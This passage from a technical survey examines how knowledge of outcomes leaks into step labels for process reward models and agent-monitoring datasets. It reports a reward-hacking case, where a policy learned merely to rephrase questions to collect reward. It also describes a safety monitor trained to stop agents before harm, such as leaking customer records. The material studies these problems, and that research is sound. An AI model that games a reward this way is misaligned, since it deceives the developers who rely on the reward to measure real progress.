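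In phase 1 of PRM800K's collection, which produced about 5% of the dataset, the policy wrote several candidates for the next step, and the solution normally continued from one that the labeller had approved. Later steps could not influence the labeller because they did not exist yet. In phase 2, the policy wrote complete solutions in advance, so later steps were available to read, and labelling ended at the first bad step. The researchers mostly picked solutions with wrong answers, so labellers could come to expect a mistake in almost every one.

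OpenAI released the instructions for both phases, and the phase 2 document contains an unusually clear rule against judging steps by results. Labellers rated each step Great, Okay or Bad. A Great step had to be correct, easy to verify, appropriate in context and insightful. A step could still be Great if it led in the wrong direction, as long as this was not immediately obvious. The stated reason is that the model should learn to recover from attempts that don't work out. A step was Bad if it led into an "immediately obvious dead end". Both ratings depend on what a reader could tell at that point in the solution, so the scheme combines validity with reasonableness at the time.

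One example in the instructions shows how this works. The problem is to solve x² + x = 0, and the solution has three steps:

1. The equation is equivalent to x(x + 1) = 0.
2. If x is not 0, dividing by x gives x + 1 = 0.
3. The answer is x = −1.

The answer is incomplete, because x = 0 is also a solution. A labeller who knows this could trace the omission back to step 2, which sets the case x = 0 aside. The instructions instead rate step 2 Great, or perhaps Okay because it leaves some confusion about that case, and place the error at step 3. Nothing in step 2 is false, and the solution could still have returned to x = 0 later.

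Lightman and colleagues' paper describes the top rating a little differently. A positive step had to make progress towards the solution, and a correct, reasonable step that made none was neutral. A labeller who knows the answer may find it hard to credit a sensible but fruitless step with progress. Any resulting downgrades from Great to Okay probably did limited harm to their PRM's solution scores, because the best-performing scoring rule treated neutral steps as positive. They would matter more to a developer who rewards the two ratings differently.

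The instructions show what labellers were supposed to do, but they don't prove that the labels are free of outcome bias. People in the outcome-bias experiments also knew that results should not count, and results still influenced their judgments. To find out how closely labellers followed the instructions, a researcher would have to compare ratings of the same steps shown with different endings.

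### Judge models with the answer or the ending

That comparison is easier with judge models than with people, because a fresh session of a model has no memory of another version of the case. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) made it with document summaries. A judge model compared two summaries, one by a language model and one by an older program that extracts sentences. The researchers kept the texts the same and varied what the judge saw about their origin across five conditions: no labels, true labels, swapped labels, a credible-looking badge on the summaries that provided no information, and swapped labels followed by the true ones.

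Using 1,000 summaries, Tapwal and colleagues found that the labels and the empty badges substantially influenced the judges. They also measured cases in which the verdict stayed the same but the explanation shifted towards the label. A judge's written reasons may therefore be a poor check on whether a cue influenced it. The judges were more stable when they had to first write down evidence for each criterion, with quotations from the source, and then score the summaries from those notes alone.

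The labels in this experiment named the author of a summary. How a run ended is a better clue to the quality of a step, because a judge that learns a run failed has a real reason to suspect a mistake somewhere. Showing the judge the true ending can therefore make it both more accurate and more biased, and the two effects are hard to separate. The swapped condition is especially useful because the false ending provides no information about the step, so any shift towards it is an error.

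The closest comparison so far for individual steps is Liu and colleagues' test in the simulated household, where the judge gave higher scores once it could read the complete run. Without correct labels for the same actions, we can't tell whether the new scores were more accurate.

Labels can easily become more accurate and more biased at the same time. In a hypothetical example, a judge labels 1,000 steps twice, first from the prefix and then from the whole run, and someone with a formal proof of every step counts the mistakes.

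| Steps | Ending of the run | Number of steps | Wrong labels from the prefix | Wrong labels from the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | Success | 400 | 40 | 8 |
| Valid | Failure | 400 | 40 | 60 |
| Invalid | Success | 20 | 10 | 18 |
| Invalid | Failure | 180 | 90 | 36 |
| All | | 1,000 | 180 | 122 |

Reading the whole run raises the judge's accuracy from 82.0% to 87.8%. But the share of valid steps it rejects rises from 10% to 15% in failed runs and falls from 10% to 2% in successful ones. It also misses 18 of the 20 invalid steps in successful runs, up from 10. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would prefer the labels made from whole runs and notice neither change. Successful runs contain too few invalid steps to affect overall accuracy much, but checking the final answer cannot catch these errors.

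Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) also argue, in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, that a judge limited to the prefix will put the error in the wrong place. A mistaken step can look plausible until its consequences appear, and a judge that reads forwards and stops at the first step it rejects will then blame one of those consequences. Their method checks whether the problem and the preceding steps support each step, and whether that step supports the next one. If the first condition holds but the second doesn't, the method treats the step as suspicious, examines that part of the solution in more detail, and finally compares several candidates for the original error.

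The two-question test provably never flags an error later than the first question alone, and it sometimes flags one earlier. An earlier flag is not necessarily more accurate, however. In the algebra solution, step 2, 2(p + 3) + 3p = 31, follows from the problem, but step 3, 2p + 3 + 3p = 31, does not follow from step 2. The two-question test flags step 2, even though it is sound, because it does not support step 3. The forward test flags step 3, where the error is.

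Wang, Yang and colleagues allow for this, since they use the alarm only as a starting point for the final comparison. Their argument is strongest for judges that make mistakes. A judge that could tell perfectly whether each step follows from the problem and the earlier steps would always find the first error by reading forwards. Actual judges miss some errors, which the next step can help them notice. But the next step can also lead them to blame the wrong step, as the algebra example shows, so any gain from using later steps has to be demonstrated on solutions where the location of the error is known.

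### Agent runs labelled backwards from the failure

Most after-the-fact labelling of agent runs starts from a failure and looks for its cause. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) introduced Who&When, a widely used collection of such labels for 184 failed runs by teams of agents. For each run, human annotators named the agent responsible and the decisive step, defined as the step whose correction would have avoided the failure.

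Who&When tested automatic methods on these runs with and without the correct answer to the task. This comparison measures how much the answer helps a model reproduce the human labels. It can't establish whether the answer biases the model, because the annotators knew that every run had failed, so their labels also contain hindsight. A model that reasons backwards from the failure as the annotators did will score higher, whether or not the step it blames was a poor choice when the agent took it.

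Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Anthropic's language model Claude read 88 of the same runs from beginning to end and record the earliest fault that led to the failure, without using the human labels. The fault Claude recorded came before the human-marked step in 37 runs, at the same step in 40 and after it in 11. When it came earlier, the median gap was three steps, and the human-marked step usually acted on a wrong assumption already present in a plan or list of facts. When it came later, the human-marked step was in most cases a real error that the agents went on to repair, and a different fault caused the failure.

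Wang, Wen and colleagues note that the two labels mark different things, and an origin will often precede the step that could have prevented the failure, so the 37 runs should not be read as errors by the human annotators. The gap does not measure leakage either, since both the people and the model knew the runs had failed. The study does show that knowing the ending does not settle where an error is. Two labellers who both knew the ending placed the error within one step of each other in only 59% of runs, and in 45% of the longer, hand-built ones. Some of the disagreement may be the model's own error, since the researchers have not yet had people check its records.

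Other results from the same study are more relevant to whether the agents acted reasonably. The study covered 95 failures, including seven runs from a second collection. In 68 of them, the record contained evidence contradicting the agent's mistaken belief before the failure became visible. In 32 of those, the evidence was already there when the fault first occurred. In the other 36 it appeared later, so a labeller who used it to condemn the original step would be judging the agent by information it did not have.

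The protocol also included a label for the kind of fault each run began with. The most common label, given to 40 runs, was a wrong decision despite adequate information. In only four runs was the task description so defective that the agent could not have known better. These figures may overstate the agents' carelessness, because the model that judged the information "adequate" had read the entire failed run. Fischhoff's participants changed their minds about which facts were relevant once they knew an ending, and a model may do the same. Labelling the same decisions from the prefix alone would give a fairer count.

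A plain text search of the Who&When files turned up a different problem. In 26 of the 58 hand-built runs, the model provider's content filter blocked the agent that directs the others. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Human annotators blamed an agent other than the blocked one in 21 of the 25. Those agents may well have made serious mistakes before the block, so the labels are not necessarily wrong. But annotators who must blame an agent for every failure will find one to blame, even when the surrounding software produced the final answer. Labels for successful runs would not have this problem, because annotators don't have to blame an agent in them.

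*CodeTracer* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives an explicit procedure for the backward search in coding agents' runs. An annotator starts from the failing test, finds the step that produced the error, and asks which earlier decision led to it. The annotator repeats this until the preceding steps contain no error or the cause lies outside the agent's decisions, then labels the step where the search stops "error critical". The researchers did the annotation themselves, with access to the reference solution and every run of the same task by different agents and models. In successful runs, they marked steps that were redundant or that the agent later reversed.

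In the coding example, this scheme would probably label step 2 redundant, since opening the options file contributed nothing to the repair. Suppose instead that the agent had opened the same file, wrongly changed one of its settings, and failed the tests. An annotator tracing the failure backward would reach the edit, and a careful one would stop there, because opening the file was not an error. But an annotator can always ask what led to a decision, and only their sense of what counts as an error tells them where to stop. One who knows that the reference solution leaves the options file alone might go a step too far and blame the agent for opening it.

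Seeing all the runs side by side could partly correct this. If another agent opened the same file first and still succeeded, the annotator can see that the step did not make failure inevitable, which a single failed run would not show. Two annotators independently labelled each run in a random 15% sample and agreed well on the error-critical step (kappa 0.73). But both had the same reference solution, so they may also have shared any bias that came with it.

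Li and colleagues also tested whether a diagnosis is useful. Their automatic method located the error in a failed run, and the same model then retried the task with the diagnosis as a hint and the same budget. Success rates rose for every model they tried. This is good evidence that the hints help, which is what a developer wants from a debugging tool, but weaker evidence for the step labels. The method's best F1 score, which combines the share of its chosen steps that annotators had marked with the share of marked steps it found, was 48%, so many of the helpful hints pointed at steps that the annotators had not marked. An agent with a hint also knows something it did not know the first time, so its success on the second attempt does not show that its original choice was unreasonable.

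Developers can use the same kind of label to train a model that has to act before the ending is known. In *StepSafe*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor that reads each action an agent proposes and decides whether to let it continue, ask a question or stop it. A language model made the training labels after reading each complete run and an existing verdict on whether it was safe. In an unsafe run, it marked the first action that revealed the risk, the first that broke the rules, and the last at which stopping would still prevent the harm. Steps before the first mark were labeled Continue, those from the first mark until the second were labeled Ask, and those from the second until the third were labeled Stop. In a safe run, every step was labeled Continue.

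Hindsight can most easily enter at the first mark. An agent might open a file of customer records in two runs, then send the records to an outsider in the first and write an authorised report in the second. The labeller might decide that opening the file revealed the risk in the first run and label it Ask, but the same action in the second run has to be labelled Continue. If everything before it is also the same, the monitor receives both labels for one prefix and learns how often such a prefix ends badly. That could be a useful warning, but the label was supposed to mark the point where the risk became visible.

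The instructions to the labeller address part of this problem. The first mark requires concrete evidence of intent or preparation, and harmless information gathering does not break the rules merely because the agent does something unsafe later. An attempt at irreversible harm counts even if it fails. Gu and colleagues also added a second model that was given only the prefix and the proposed label, without the verdict on the run or the labeller's reasons. This model could accept, revise or reject the label. Automatic checks then ensured that accepted labels did not refer to future events.

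This safeguard is stronger than those reported for the other agent datasets here. It should remove labels that have no support in the prefix, but it may let through labels that have only a little. The proposed label comes from a model that has read the ending, so a verifier that tends to accept plausible suggestions will pass on some information about the ending. For example, opening a file of customer records can look suspicious enough to justify Ask once that label has been suggested, even if a reader who saw no suggestion would have chosen Continue.

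Gu and colleagues also checked the labels by comparing, for each of 14 monitors, the share of unsafe runs it caught in time with the share it caught at all. The two measures ranked the monitors almost identically, with a correlation of 0.991. If the labeller had routinely placed the harm too early, many correct interventions would have counted as late and the measures would have diverged. This check mainly tests the last mark and provides little evidence about the first.

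Sometimes a label depends on the rest of the run by design. In *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026) wanted to warn of failure while a web agent was still working. In each failed run, they looked for the key step, which is the first critical error that was associated with the failure and that the agent did not later correct. They labelled prefixes before that step as on track and prefixes from that step onwards as heading for failure, because copying the final result to every prefix would mark the sound opening of a failed run as failing. They labelled all prefixes of successful runs as on track.

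A judge model found the key steps by reading each failed run twice, first to list possible errors and any recovery from them, and then to choose the earliest error that qualified. In a check against human labels on 150 runs, 80.0% of its choices were within one step of the human choice, and 89.8% of the resulting prefix labels agreed. Human labelers also need to know the rest of the run to apply the definition, so this agreement is evidence that the judge applies the definition well, but not that its labels are free of hindsight. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the label is unknown at the time of monitoring, and they train their monitor to estimate its probability from the prefix.

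For that purpose, using later steps is legitimate, but the label would be misleading as a judgement of the step. Suppose a web agent sets the wrong date filter. In 60% of runs it notices the mistake and goes on to succeed. In the other 40% the mistake goes uncorrected and the agent fails. The step gets a failing label only in those failed runs, although it is equally wrong in all of them. The label also differs from value, because a prefix with no errors counts as on track even if the agent usually fails later. It measures the chance that a mistake already made will make the run fail, and a single recorded run provides only one sample of that chance. To estimate it for a particular prefix, a developer would have to let the agent continue from there many times.

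## Labels from sampled continuations

Researchers now commonly label steps in mathematical solutions by having a model finish the solution many times from the same prefix, because this requires only a reference answer and no annotators. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) used this method in *Math-Shepherd* to train a PRM without human step labels. They took the idea from Monte Carlo tree search, in which a game-playing program evaluates a position by playing on from it, and defined a step's quality as "its potential to deduce the correct answer".

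### From a prefix to a label

The procedure works as follows:

1. Cut a recorded solution after step t and throw away the suffix.
2. Give the problem and the prefix to a model, here called the sampler, and let it finish the solution K times.
3. Compare the K final answers with the reference answer.
4. Turn the number of successes into a label.

Write a₁ to a_K for the sampled answers and a* for the reference. The last step has two common versions:

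soft label: y = (number of answers aⱼ equal to a*) / K

hard label: y = 1 if at least one aⱼ equals a*, and 0 otherwise.

Let V be the sampler's true success rate from the prefix. If the K rollouts are independent, the soft label has mean V and variance V(1 − V)/K. The variance is largest at V = 0.5, where eight rollouts give a standard deviation of about 0.18, and halving that takes 32 rollouts. *From Static to Dynamic* (Ma, Qi and colleagues, 2025) therefore starts with six rollouts per step and adds more, up to 32, only where the success rate is still uncertain. The hard label equals 1 with probability 1 − (1 − V)^K.

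Suppose a sampler finishes the pens-and-notebooks solution eight times from each of three prefixes, with these invented results.

| The prefix ends with | Successes | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 2: 2(p + 3) + 3p = 31 | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Step 3: 2p + 3 + 3p = 31 | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 1 |
| Step 4: 5p = 28 | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

In one rollout from step 3, the sampler corrected the 3 to a 6 and reached the right answer. That single success gives the faulty expansion in step 3 a positive hard label, so the first error appears to be at step 4. The soft labels correctly drop sharply at step 3, but they also score step 2 below 1 even though it contains no error.

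Wang, Li and colleagues ran eight rollouts from every step of about 440,000 solutions and trained their PRM on hard labels, mainly because hard labels suited a standard language-model training setup. When the PRM chose among 256 solutions per problem from a 67-billion-parameter model, it picked a correct one for 47.0% of problems in a test set from MATH, compared with 45.3% for an ORM.

Sampling rollouts from every step takes a lot of computation. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces OmegaPRM, which uses fewer rollouts by looking for the first error with binary search. It takes a solution with a wrong answer and samples eight rollouts from the midpoint. If any succeeds, it treats the first half as correct and searches the second half. If none succeeds, it searches the first half. For a solution in 16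 pieces, this takes four rounds and 32 rollouts, compared with 128 for checking every piece. OmegaPRM also stores the rollouts in a tree and reuses them as new solutions to search. With the same amount of computation, it produced 75 times as many labels as the exhaustive method.

The search finds the first error reliably only if every sound prefix leads to at least one success and no faulty prefix does. Luo and colleagues state this assumption and, to guard against violations, dropped problems that the model always or never solved in 32 attempts. But a model that solves a problem half the time can still fail nearly every time it continues from a particular sound prefix.

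### Sound steps that fail and false steps that succeed

The table shows how likely two hypothetical steps from different problems are to get a positive label under different rules. The first step is sound, but the rest of its problem is so hard that the sampler succeeds from there only 5% of the time. The second is false, but the sampler corrects the mistake 30% of the time.

| Rule for a positive label | Sound step, V = 0.05 | False step, V = 0.30 |
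|---|---|---|
| At least 1 success in 4 | 0.19 | 0.76 |
| At least 1 success in 8 | 0.34 | 0.94 |
| At least 2 successes in 8 | 0.06 | 0.74 |
| At least 1 success in 32 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

With eight rollouts and the usual rule, the sound step gets a negative label about two-thirds of the time, and the false step almost always gets a positive one. Changing K or the threshold cannot make the sound step more likely than the false step to get a positive label, because the chance of reaching any given number of successes rises with V, and V is higher after the false step.

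OmegaPRM's binary search can err in opposite directions in the same two cases. If the midpoint falls just after the false step, there is a 94% chance that the search moves on to the second half and places the error too late. If the midpoint falls just after the sound step, there is a 66% chance that all eight rollouts fail and the search goes back to earlier steps, which contain no error.

More rollouts make hard labels more lenient, because any step from which success is possible will eventually produce a successful rollout. Wang, Li and colleagues compared their method's labels with labels they assigned by hand to 160 steps from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. With a 70-billion-parameter sampler, the hard labels were 86% accurate at K = 4 rollouts per step. As K increased, the hard labels became less accurate, while soft labels moved closer to the human ones.

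*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, from a team at Alibaba, tested every threshold from one eighth to seven eighths and found that PRMs got worse at both finding errors and choosing solutions as the threshold rose. The example suggests one reason. Requiring a second success cuts the false step's chance of a positive label by about a fifth, from 0.94 to 0.74, but cuts the sound step's chance by more than four fifths.

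Developers could instead keep the hard labels and give less weight to positive labels based on few successful rollouts. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) supports this with a model of the labelling process in which a positive label is less reliable when fewer rollouts succeed. This should work well among problems of similar difficulty, but it can fail when difficulty varies. The sound step above has a 0.28 probability of producing exactly one success in eight rollouts, compared with 0.20 for the false step, so a developer who discards positive labels based on one success would discard the sound step's label more often.

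### What leaks, and for which target

Rollouts label a step using new continuations of its prefix instead of the recorded one, so two solutions that share a prefix get labels from the same distribution, regardless of how each ended. The label still depends on the reference answer, which is appropriate if the label is meant to estimate value, the sampler's probability of reaching the correct answer from that prefix. A soft label, the fraction of rollouts that are correct, therefore estimates the sampler's value without hindsight leakage.

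A hard label overstates V, but it is an unbiased estimate of 1 − (1 − V)^K, the probability that a policy succeeds when it gets K attempts and a perfect checker to pick a correct one. The label records whether that policy would have succeeded.

Both kinds of label reflect the ability of the sampler, which may not be the policy the developer cares about. Wang, Li and colleagues sampled with a 7-billion-parameter model, then used the PRM on solutions from models about ten times larger. A step from which the small model succeeds 5% of the time might be easy for the large one. The resulting error can be serious, but it isn't hindsight leakage, because the label doesn't depend on how the recorded run ended.

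The same numbers leak hindsight if the developer treats them as validity labels. The sound step in the example is valid whether the sampler succeeds from there 5% or 95% of the time, but its expected soft label moves from 0.05 to 0.95. The label depends on the answer key and on text the sampler wrote after the step, neither of which affects whether the step is valid. Increasing K averages out the sampling noise in a soft label, but the label still depends on how well the sampler finishes the problem and repairs mistakes. *SCAN* (2025), which tries to clean such labels, similarly describes a PRM trained on them as estimating the sampler's potential to reach the answer, which differs from the correctness of the step.

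A better sampler fails less often after sound steps but also recovers from more false ones, so it does not solve the problem either. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* compared hard labels from seven samplers with the human labels in PRM800K's test set and found accuracies between 61% and 67%. Among three general-purpose models of the same family, accuracy was 61% at both 7 and 14 billion parameters and 63% at 32 billion. These figures are far below the 86% that Wang, Li and colleagues found, probably in part because PRM800K contains competition problems rather than grade-school ones.

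Wang, Li and colleagues also found that a sampler's labels were closer to human labels if its training data had included the questions it was labelling steps for. They concluded that samplers should learn the questions in advance. This makes sense for problems where the main risk is that the sampler fails after a sound step. But a sampler that has memorised an answer can also reach it from a false step, so its successes are then weak evidence that the prefix is sound.

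For an agent, labels from rollouts also reflect facts about the environment. Suppose a developer wants to know whether opening export_options.py was a reasonable choice at step 2 of the coding run, and compares rollouts that begin by opening it with rollouts that begin by opening csv_writer.py. Every rollout takes place in the same repository, where the fault is in csv_writer.py, so opening that file will look better on average, although the agent had no way of knowing where the fault was. To judge the choice fairly, the developer would have to average over repositories that fit the same bug report and file names but have the fault in different places. The original rollouts still give clean labels for the value of each choice in this repository.

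Copying the recorded outcome onto every step is a rollout label with K = 1, except that all the steps share a single draw. The algebra solution failed, so copying labels step 2 with 0, even though the sampler in the example succeeded from that step in six of eight rollouts. Copied outcomes also depend on how the developer chose the solutions. If most of the chosen solutions failed, their outcomes understate V at every prefix. Fresh rollouts avoid this bias because the developer draws them after choosing the solutions. OmegaPRM deliberately searches solutions with wrong answers, so it would have this bias if it copied outcomes.

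Both methods have difficulty with long solutions. *The Critical Horizon* models a solution as a chain in which each step blurs the difference between good and bad earlier steps. If each step preserves 85% of that difference, about 4% remains after 20 steps. Fresh rollouts also pass through the remaining steps, so the success rates after a good early step and a bad one may be almost equal. In this model, the range of steps that a developer can judge grows only logarithmically with the number of rollouts.

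### Rollout, judge and human labels compared

If rollout labels measure value, a PRM trained on them should be worse at finding invalid steps than one trained on validity labels, but not necessarily worse at choosing solutions with correct answers. The Alibaba team's experiments let us check both predictions. The team trained PRMs on four sets of labels and tested how well they found errors on ProcessBench, where a model must identify the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The benchmark's F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on faulty solutions and accuracy on correct ones. The team also used each PRM to pick the best of eight solutions to each problem in seven mathematics test sets.

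| Source of the labels | Training samples | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd's data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Rollouts, the team's own data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| A judge model, same solutions | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human annotators, PRM800K | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The comparison between rollout labels and those from the judge model, a general-purpose model with 72 billion parameters, is the cleanest because both sets cover the same 860,000 solutions. The human labels differ in both their source and the solutions they cover. They are far fewer and cover only MATH problems, so their advantage is hard to attribute to quantity or range of problems.

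Rollout labels did worst on hard problems. On GSM8K, the PRM trained on the team's own rollouts scored 74.0, compared with 68.2 for human labels and 60.9 for judge labels. On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, it scored 19.8, compared with 44.3 for human labels and 36.1 for judge labels. It accepted only 54.4% of the correct Omni-MATH solutions, whereas the judge-trained PRM accepted 95.4%. This fits the example of the sound step with a 5% success rate, since on hard problems a sampler often fails after steps that contain no error. However, the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's rollouts accepted 95.0% of the correct Omni-MATH solutions and located only 4.0% of the errors. Rollout labels can evidently make a PRM too strict or too lenient, depending on the sampler and the solutions.

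A more specific test used the ProcessBench solutions that reach the right answer despite a wrong step. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels found the wrong step in 3.8% of them, averaged over four sets of problems, and the PRM trained on PRM800K found it in 38.2%. Rollouts can easily mislabel such steps. If the policy got from the wrong step to the right answer once, a similar sampler can probably do so at least once in eight attempts, which gives the step a positive hard label.

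In best-of-8 selection, the PRM trained on the team's own rollouts did best, followed by the one trained on the judge model's labels and then the one trained on human labels, the reverse of their order on ProcessBench. The differences are about one percentage point, and a majority vote among the eight answers did better than any of these PRMs, at 66.2%. The reversal is therefore weak evidence that rollout labels are better for choosing solutions. But a developer who tested the PRMs only by best-of-8 would have had no reason to suspect the large differences in how well they find errors.

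How step scores should be combined also depends on what they measure. The team multiplied all the step scores, which makes sense when each score is the probability that its step is correct. Scores that estimate value are successive forecasts of the same event. If a solution's forecasts rise from 0.5 through 0.6 and 0.8 to 0.95, their product is 0.23, although the last and best-informed forecast is 0.95. The team found that the last score alone worked best for PRMs trained on rollouts, while the product or the minimum worked better for those trained on human or judge labels.

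The team then applied what they call *consensus filtering*, keeping a solution only if the rollouts and the judge model placed the first error at the same step. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions survived. A PRM trained on these did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge labels, and much better than one trained on all the rollout labels. On a larger dataset, hard and soft labels differed little before filtering, but hard labels clearly outperformed soft ones after it. The team argues that a soft label below 1 on a correct step makes correct steps harder to distinguish from incorrect ones. On unfiltered data, Luo and colleagues had found that soft labels did better, with a step accuracy of 70.1% compared with 63.3% for hard labels.

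Filtering removes many wrong labels, but it also changes which steps remain. In the earlier example, a judge that is always right would keep the sound step only if at least one of eight rollouts succeeds (34% of the time) and the false step only if all eight fail (6% of the time). Every surviving label would be correct, but the PRM would train on few sound steps from hard problems and hardly any errors that the sampler can repair. With a real judge, wrong labels also survive when the judge and the rollouts make the same mistake.

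### Progress as the target

Rollout labels may be poor measures of validity, but a developer who wants correct final answers may not need validity. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, defend this position. A policy that is searching for a solution may have to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps on the way, and a reward for correctness alone would discourage them. Setlur and colleagues think that a step reward should instead measure *progress*, the change in the probability of success that the step brings about:

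Aₜ = V(x, s₁, …, sₜ) − V(x, s₁, …, sₜ₋₁).

In reinforcement learning, this quantity is called the advantage. It separates how good a step is from how good the position before it was. In one of their examples, a step from a promising prefix lowers the chance of success by 5 percentage points, while a step from a weaker prefix raises it by 20. A search that can keep only a few prefixes and ranks them by value keeps the harmful step and drops the helpful one.

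They measure progress with a separate model, the *prover*. The score for a step is V under the policy plus α times the progress under the prover, where α is a weight. If the prover were the policy itself, the extra term would not change the training updates, because standard methods already compute the policy's own advantage. Progress under the prover doesn't distinguish good steps from bad ones if the prover is so weak that it fails from every step or so strong that it always succeeds.

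One family of provers is the policy given K attempts and a perfect checker. The success rate of such a prover is 1 − (1 − V)^K, the same formula as for the hard label. The table shows how much progress two steps would make when measured with these provers.

| Prover | A step that raises V from 0.05 to 0.15 | A step that raises V from 0.30 to 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| The policy itself | 0.10 | 0.20 |
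| Best of 4 attempts | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Best of 32 attempts | 0.19 | 0.00 |

With four attempts, the improvement on the hard problem is much easier to see, but with 32, the improvement on the easier problem can't be seen at all. In Setlur and colleagues' experiments on MATH with a 2-billion-parameter policy, the best-of-4 prover also worked better than best-of-2 or best-of-32. In another test, a 27-billion-parameter policy gained more from a 9-billion-parameter prover than from one of its own size.

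Guided search with progress scores was more than 8% more accurate than choosing among complete solutions with an ORM. Reinforcement learning with progress scores raised accuracy by more than 6% over outcome rewards and needed a fifth to a sixth as many samples. When Setlur and colleagues instead rewarded plain value under a strong prover, the policy learned to only rephrase the question. A strong prover can solve the problem from a rephrased question, so every rephrasing earned a high reward.

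These results are good evidence that future success is a useful target for search and training. They are weaker evidence against validity labels, because the main comparisons are with ORMs and plain value scores, not with a PRM trained on human labels. The argument also does not solve the leakage problem for anyone who needs to know whether a step is true. Subtracting the earlier value removes much of the effect of a problem's difficulty, so a sound step with a 5% success rate both before and after it scores zero instead of looking like an error. But a pointless restatement also scores zero, and so does a false step that the sampler can always repair.

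Progress is also harder to measure than value, because it is the difference between two estimates. If both success rates are near one half and each estimate uses eight independent rollouts, the difference has a standard deviation of 0.25, which is more than most single steps change the success rate. Setlur and colleagues therefore train a model to predict progress from many examples. They found that a small sampling budget is better used to cover more prefixes, and a large one to run more rollouts per prefix.

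### Correcting rollouts or doing without them

Researchers who do want labels to measure validity have tried to correct them. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* discounts successful rollouts that explicitly revise the step in question. This raised label accuracy for a 7-billion-parameter general-purpose sampler from 61% to 68%, or to 71% with a larger judge model. A PRM trained on corrected labels scored 44.3 on ProcessBench, up from 30.4.

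This correction can only remove undeserved successes. When a sound step leads to eight failures, there is no revision to find, and the failures don't show whether the step or something later was at fault. The method handles these cases during training by comparing the PRM's scores with the labels after each round and replacing any label that differs from the score by more than a set amount. Repeating this raised the ProcessBench score to 57.4, which suggests that many of the remaining errors were irregular enough for the PRM to average out over similar steps. An error that affects all similar steps in the same way would appear in the PRM's scores too, so this method would preserve it.

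Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, dispense with most of the sampling. They ask how much a step changes the probability that a language model assigns to the correct answer, compared with several wrong answers:

r = [log P(correct answer, with the step) − log P(correct answer, without it)] − the average of the same difference over the wrong answers.

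If a step raises the probability of the right answer from 0.10 to 0.30 and lowers that of a single wrong answer from 0.20 to 0.10, the score is log 3 − log 0.5, or about 1.8. The model only has to read the candidate answers, so labelling took 84% less time and generated 98% fewer tokens than with eight rollouts. On PRMBench, another test of step-level judgement, a PRM trained on these labels scored 58.8, against 38.8 for one trained on rollouts.

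Without rollouts, the label no longer depends on which continuations are sampled, but it depends even more directly on the answer key because the formula contains the correct answer. If the algebra policy guesses "p is probably 5" after step 1, the probability of the answer 5 jumps and the guess gets an excellent score. A sound but routine rearrangement may barely move the probability and get a score near zero. These labels measure changes in the labelling model's confidence in the correct answer, so they have the same limits as other measures of progress when used to judge validity. Lee and colleagues also found the scores noisy for the earliest steps, when the model is still very uncertain about the answer. A version that used rollouts for the beginning of each solution did slightly better on PRMBench, at 60.7, and still reduced the time by 70%.

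*The Weakest Link Tells It All* rejects rollout labels on principle because they let a step's score depend on what comes after it, so later errors can lower the score of an early step. This objection is correct if the target is validity, but the later errors come from the sampler, not from the recorded solution. A fresh rollout from step 2 of the algebra solution does not contain the recorded slip at step 3, so step 2's score instead reflects the errors that the sampler tends to make from there on.

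The alternative starts from the principle that a solution is correct only if every step is. A PRM estimates, for each prefix, the probability pₜ that it already contains an error. The method combines these into one probability that the whole solution is wrong:

P(wrong) = Σ wₜpₜ, where wₜ is proportional to exp(pₜ/α) and the weights sum to 1.

Training compares only this combined probability with the recorded outcome, so it needs no step labels or sampled rollouts. Prefixes that look more suspicious get more weight. For the algebra solution, if the PRM gives 0.1 to the prefixes ending at steps 1 and 2 and 0.9 to the other three, the combined probability with α = 1 is 0.72, compared with a plain average of 0.58. Using only the largest pₜ would follow the principle more literally, but it failed in practice. The last prefix contains the whole solution, so the PRM learned to judge only that prefix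 and gave meaningless scores to the rest, which made it an ORM. The weighted sum prevents this by giving every prefix some influence.

With the same 7-billion-parameter model, this method reached a ProcessBench score of 40.2, compared with 27.8 for Math-Shepherd's rollout labels and 30.8 for OmegaPRM. The researchers chose α using ProcessBench's MATH problems, which gave their method some advantage there. On the other three sets, the method averages 37.3 and Math-Shepherd's labels average 26.7, so the lead does not come from that choice.

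The method still learns from outcomes. The paper acknowledges that when a solution reaches the right answer through a wrong step, training treats every prefix of that solution as free of errors, even one that contains a lucky guess or the first of two mistakes that cancel. Its proof that training finds the true labels also assumes a limit on how much more often a sound prefix appears in failed solutions than in successful ones. On a problem that the policy almost never solves, sound opening steps appear almost entirely in failures, so the PRM can recognise them as sound only if they resemble steps from problems that the policy does solve.

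## When later information makes a label better

Rollout methods discard the recorded ending of a trajectory and generate new ones, which is wasteful if the recorded ending already contains evidence about how much each step contributed. The case for using that ending rests on three claims: later events help separate skill from luck, evaluators who have seen the consequences are harder to fool, and some errors can't be seen until they cause problems.

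### Crediting an action by looking backwards

In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, training makes an action more likely in proportion to G − b, where G is the return (the total reward from that step on) and b is a *baseline*, usually the return expected before the action. One run's return mixes the effect of the action with the effects of everything that followed, so training needs many runs to average out the irrelevant part.

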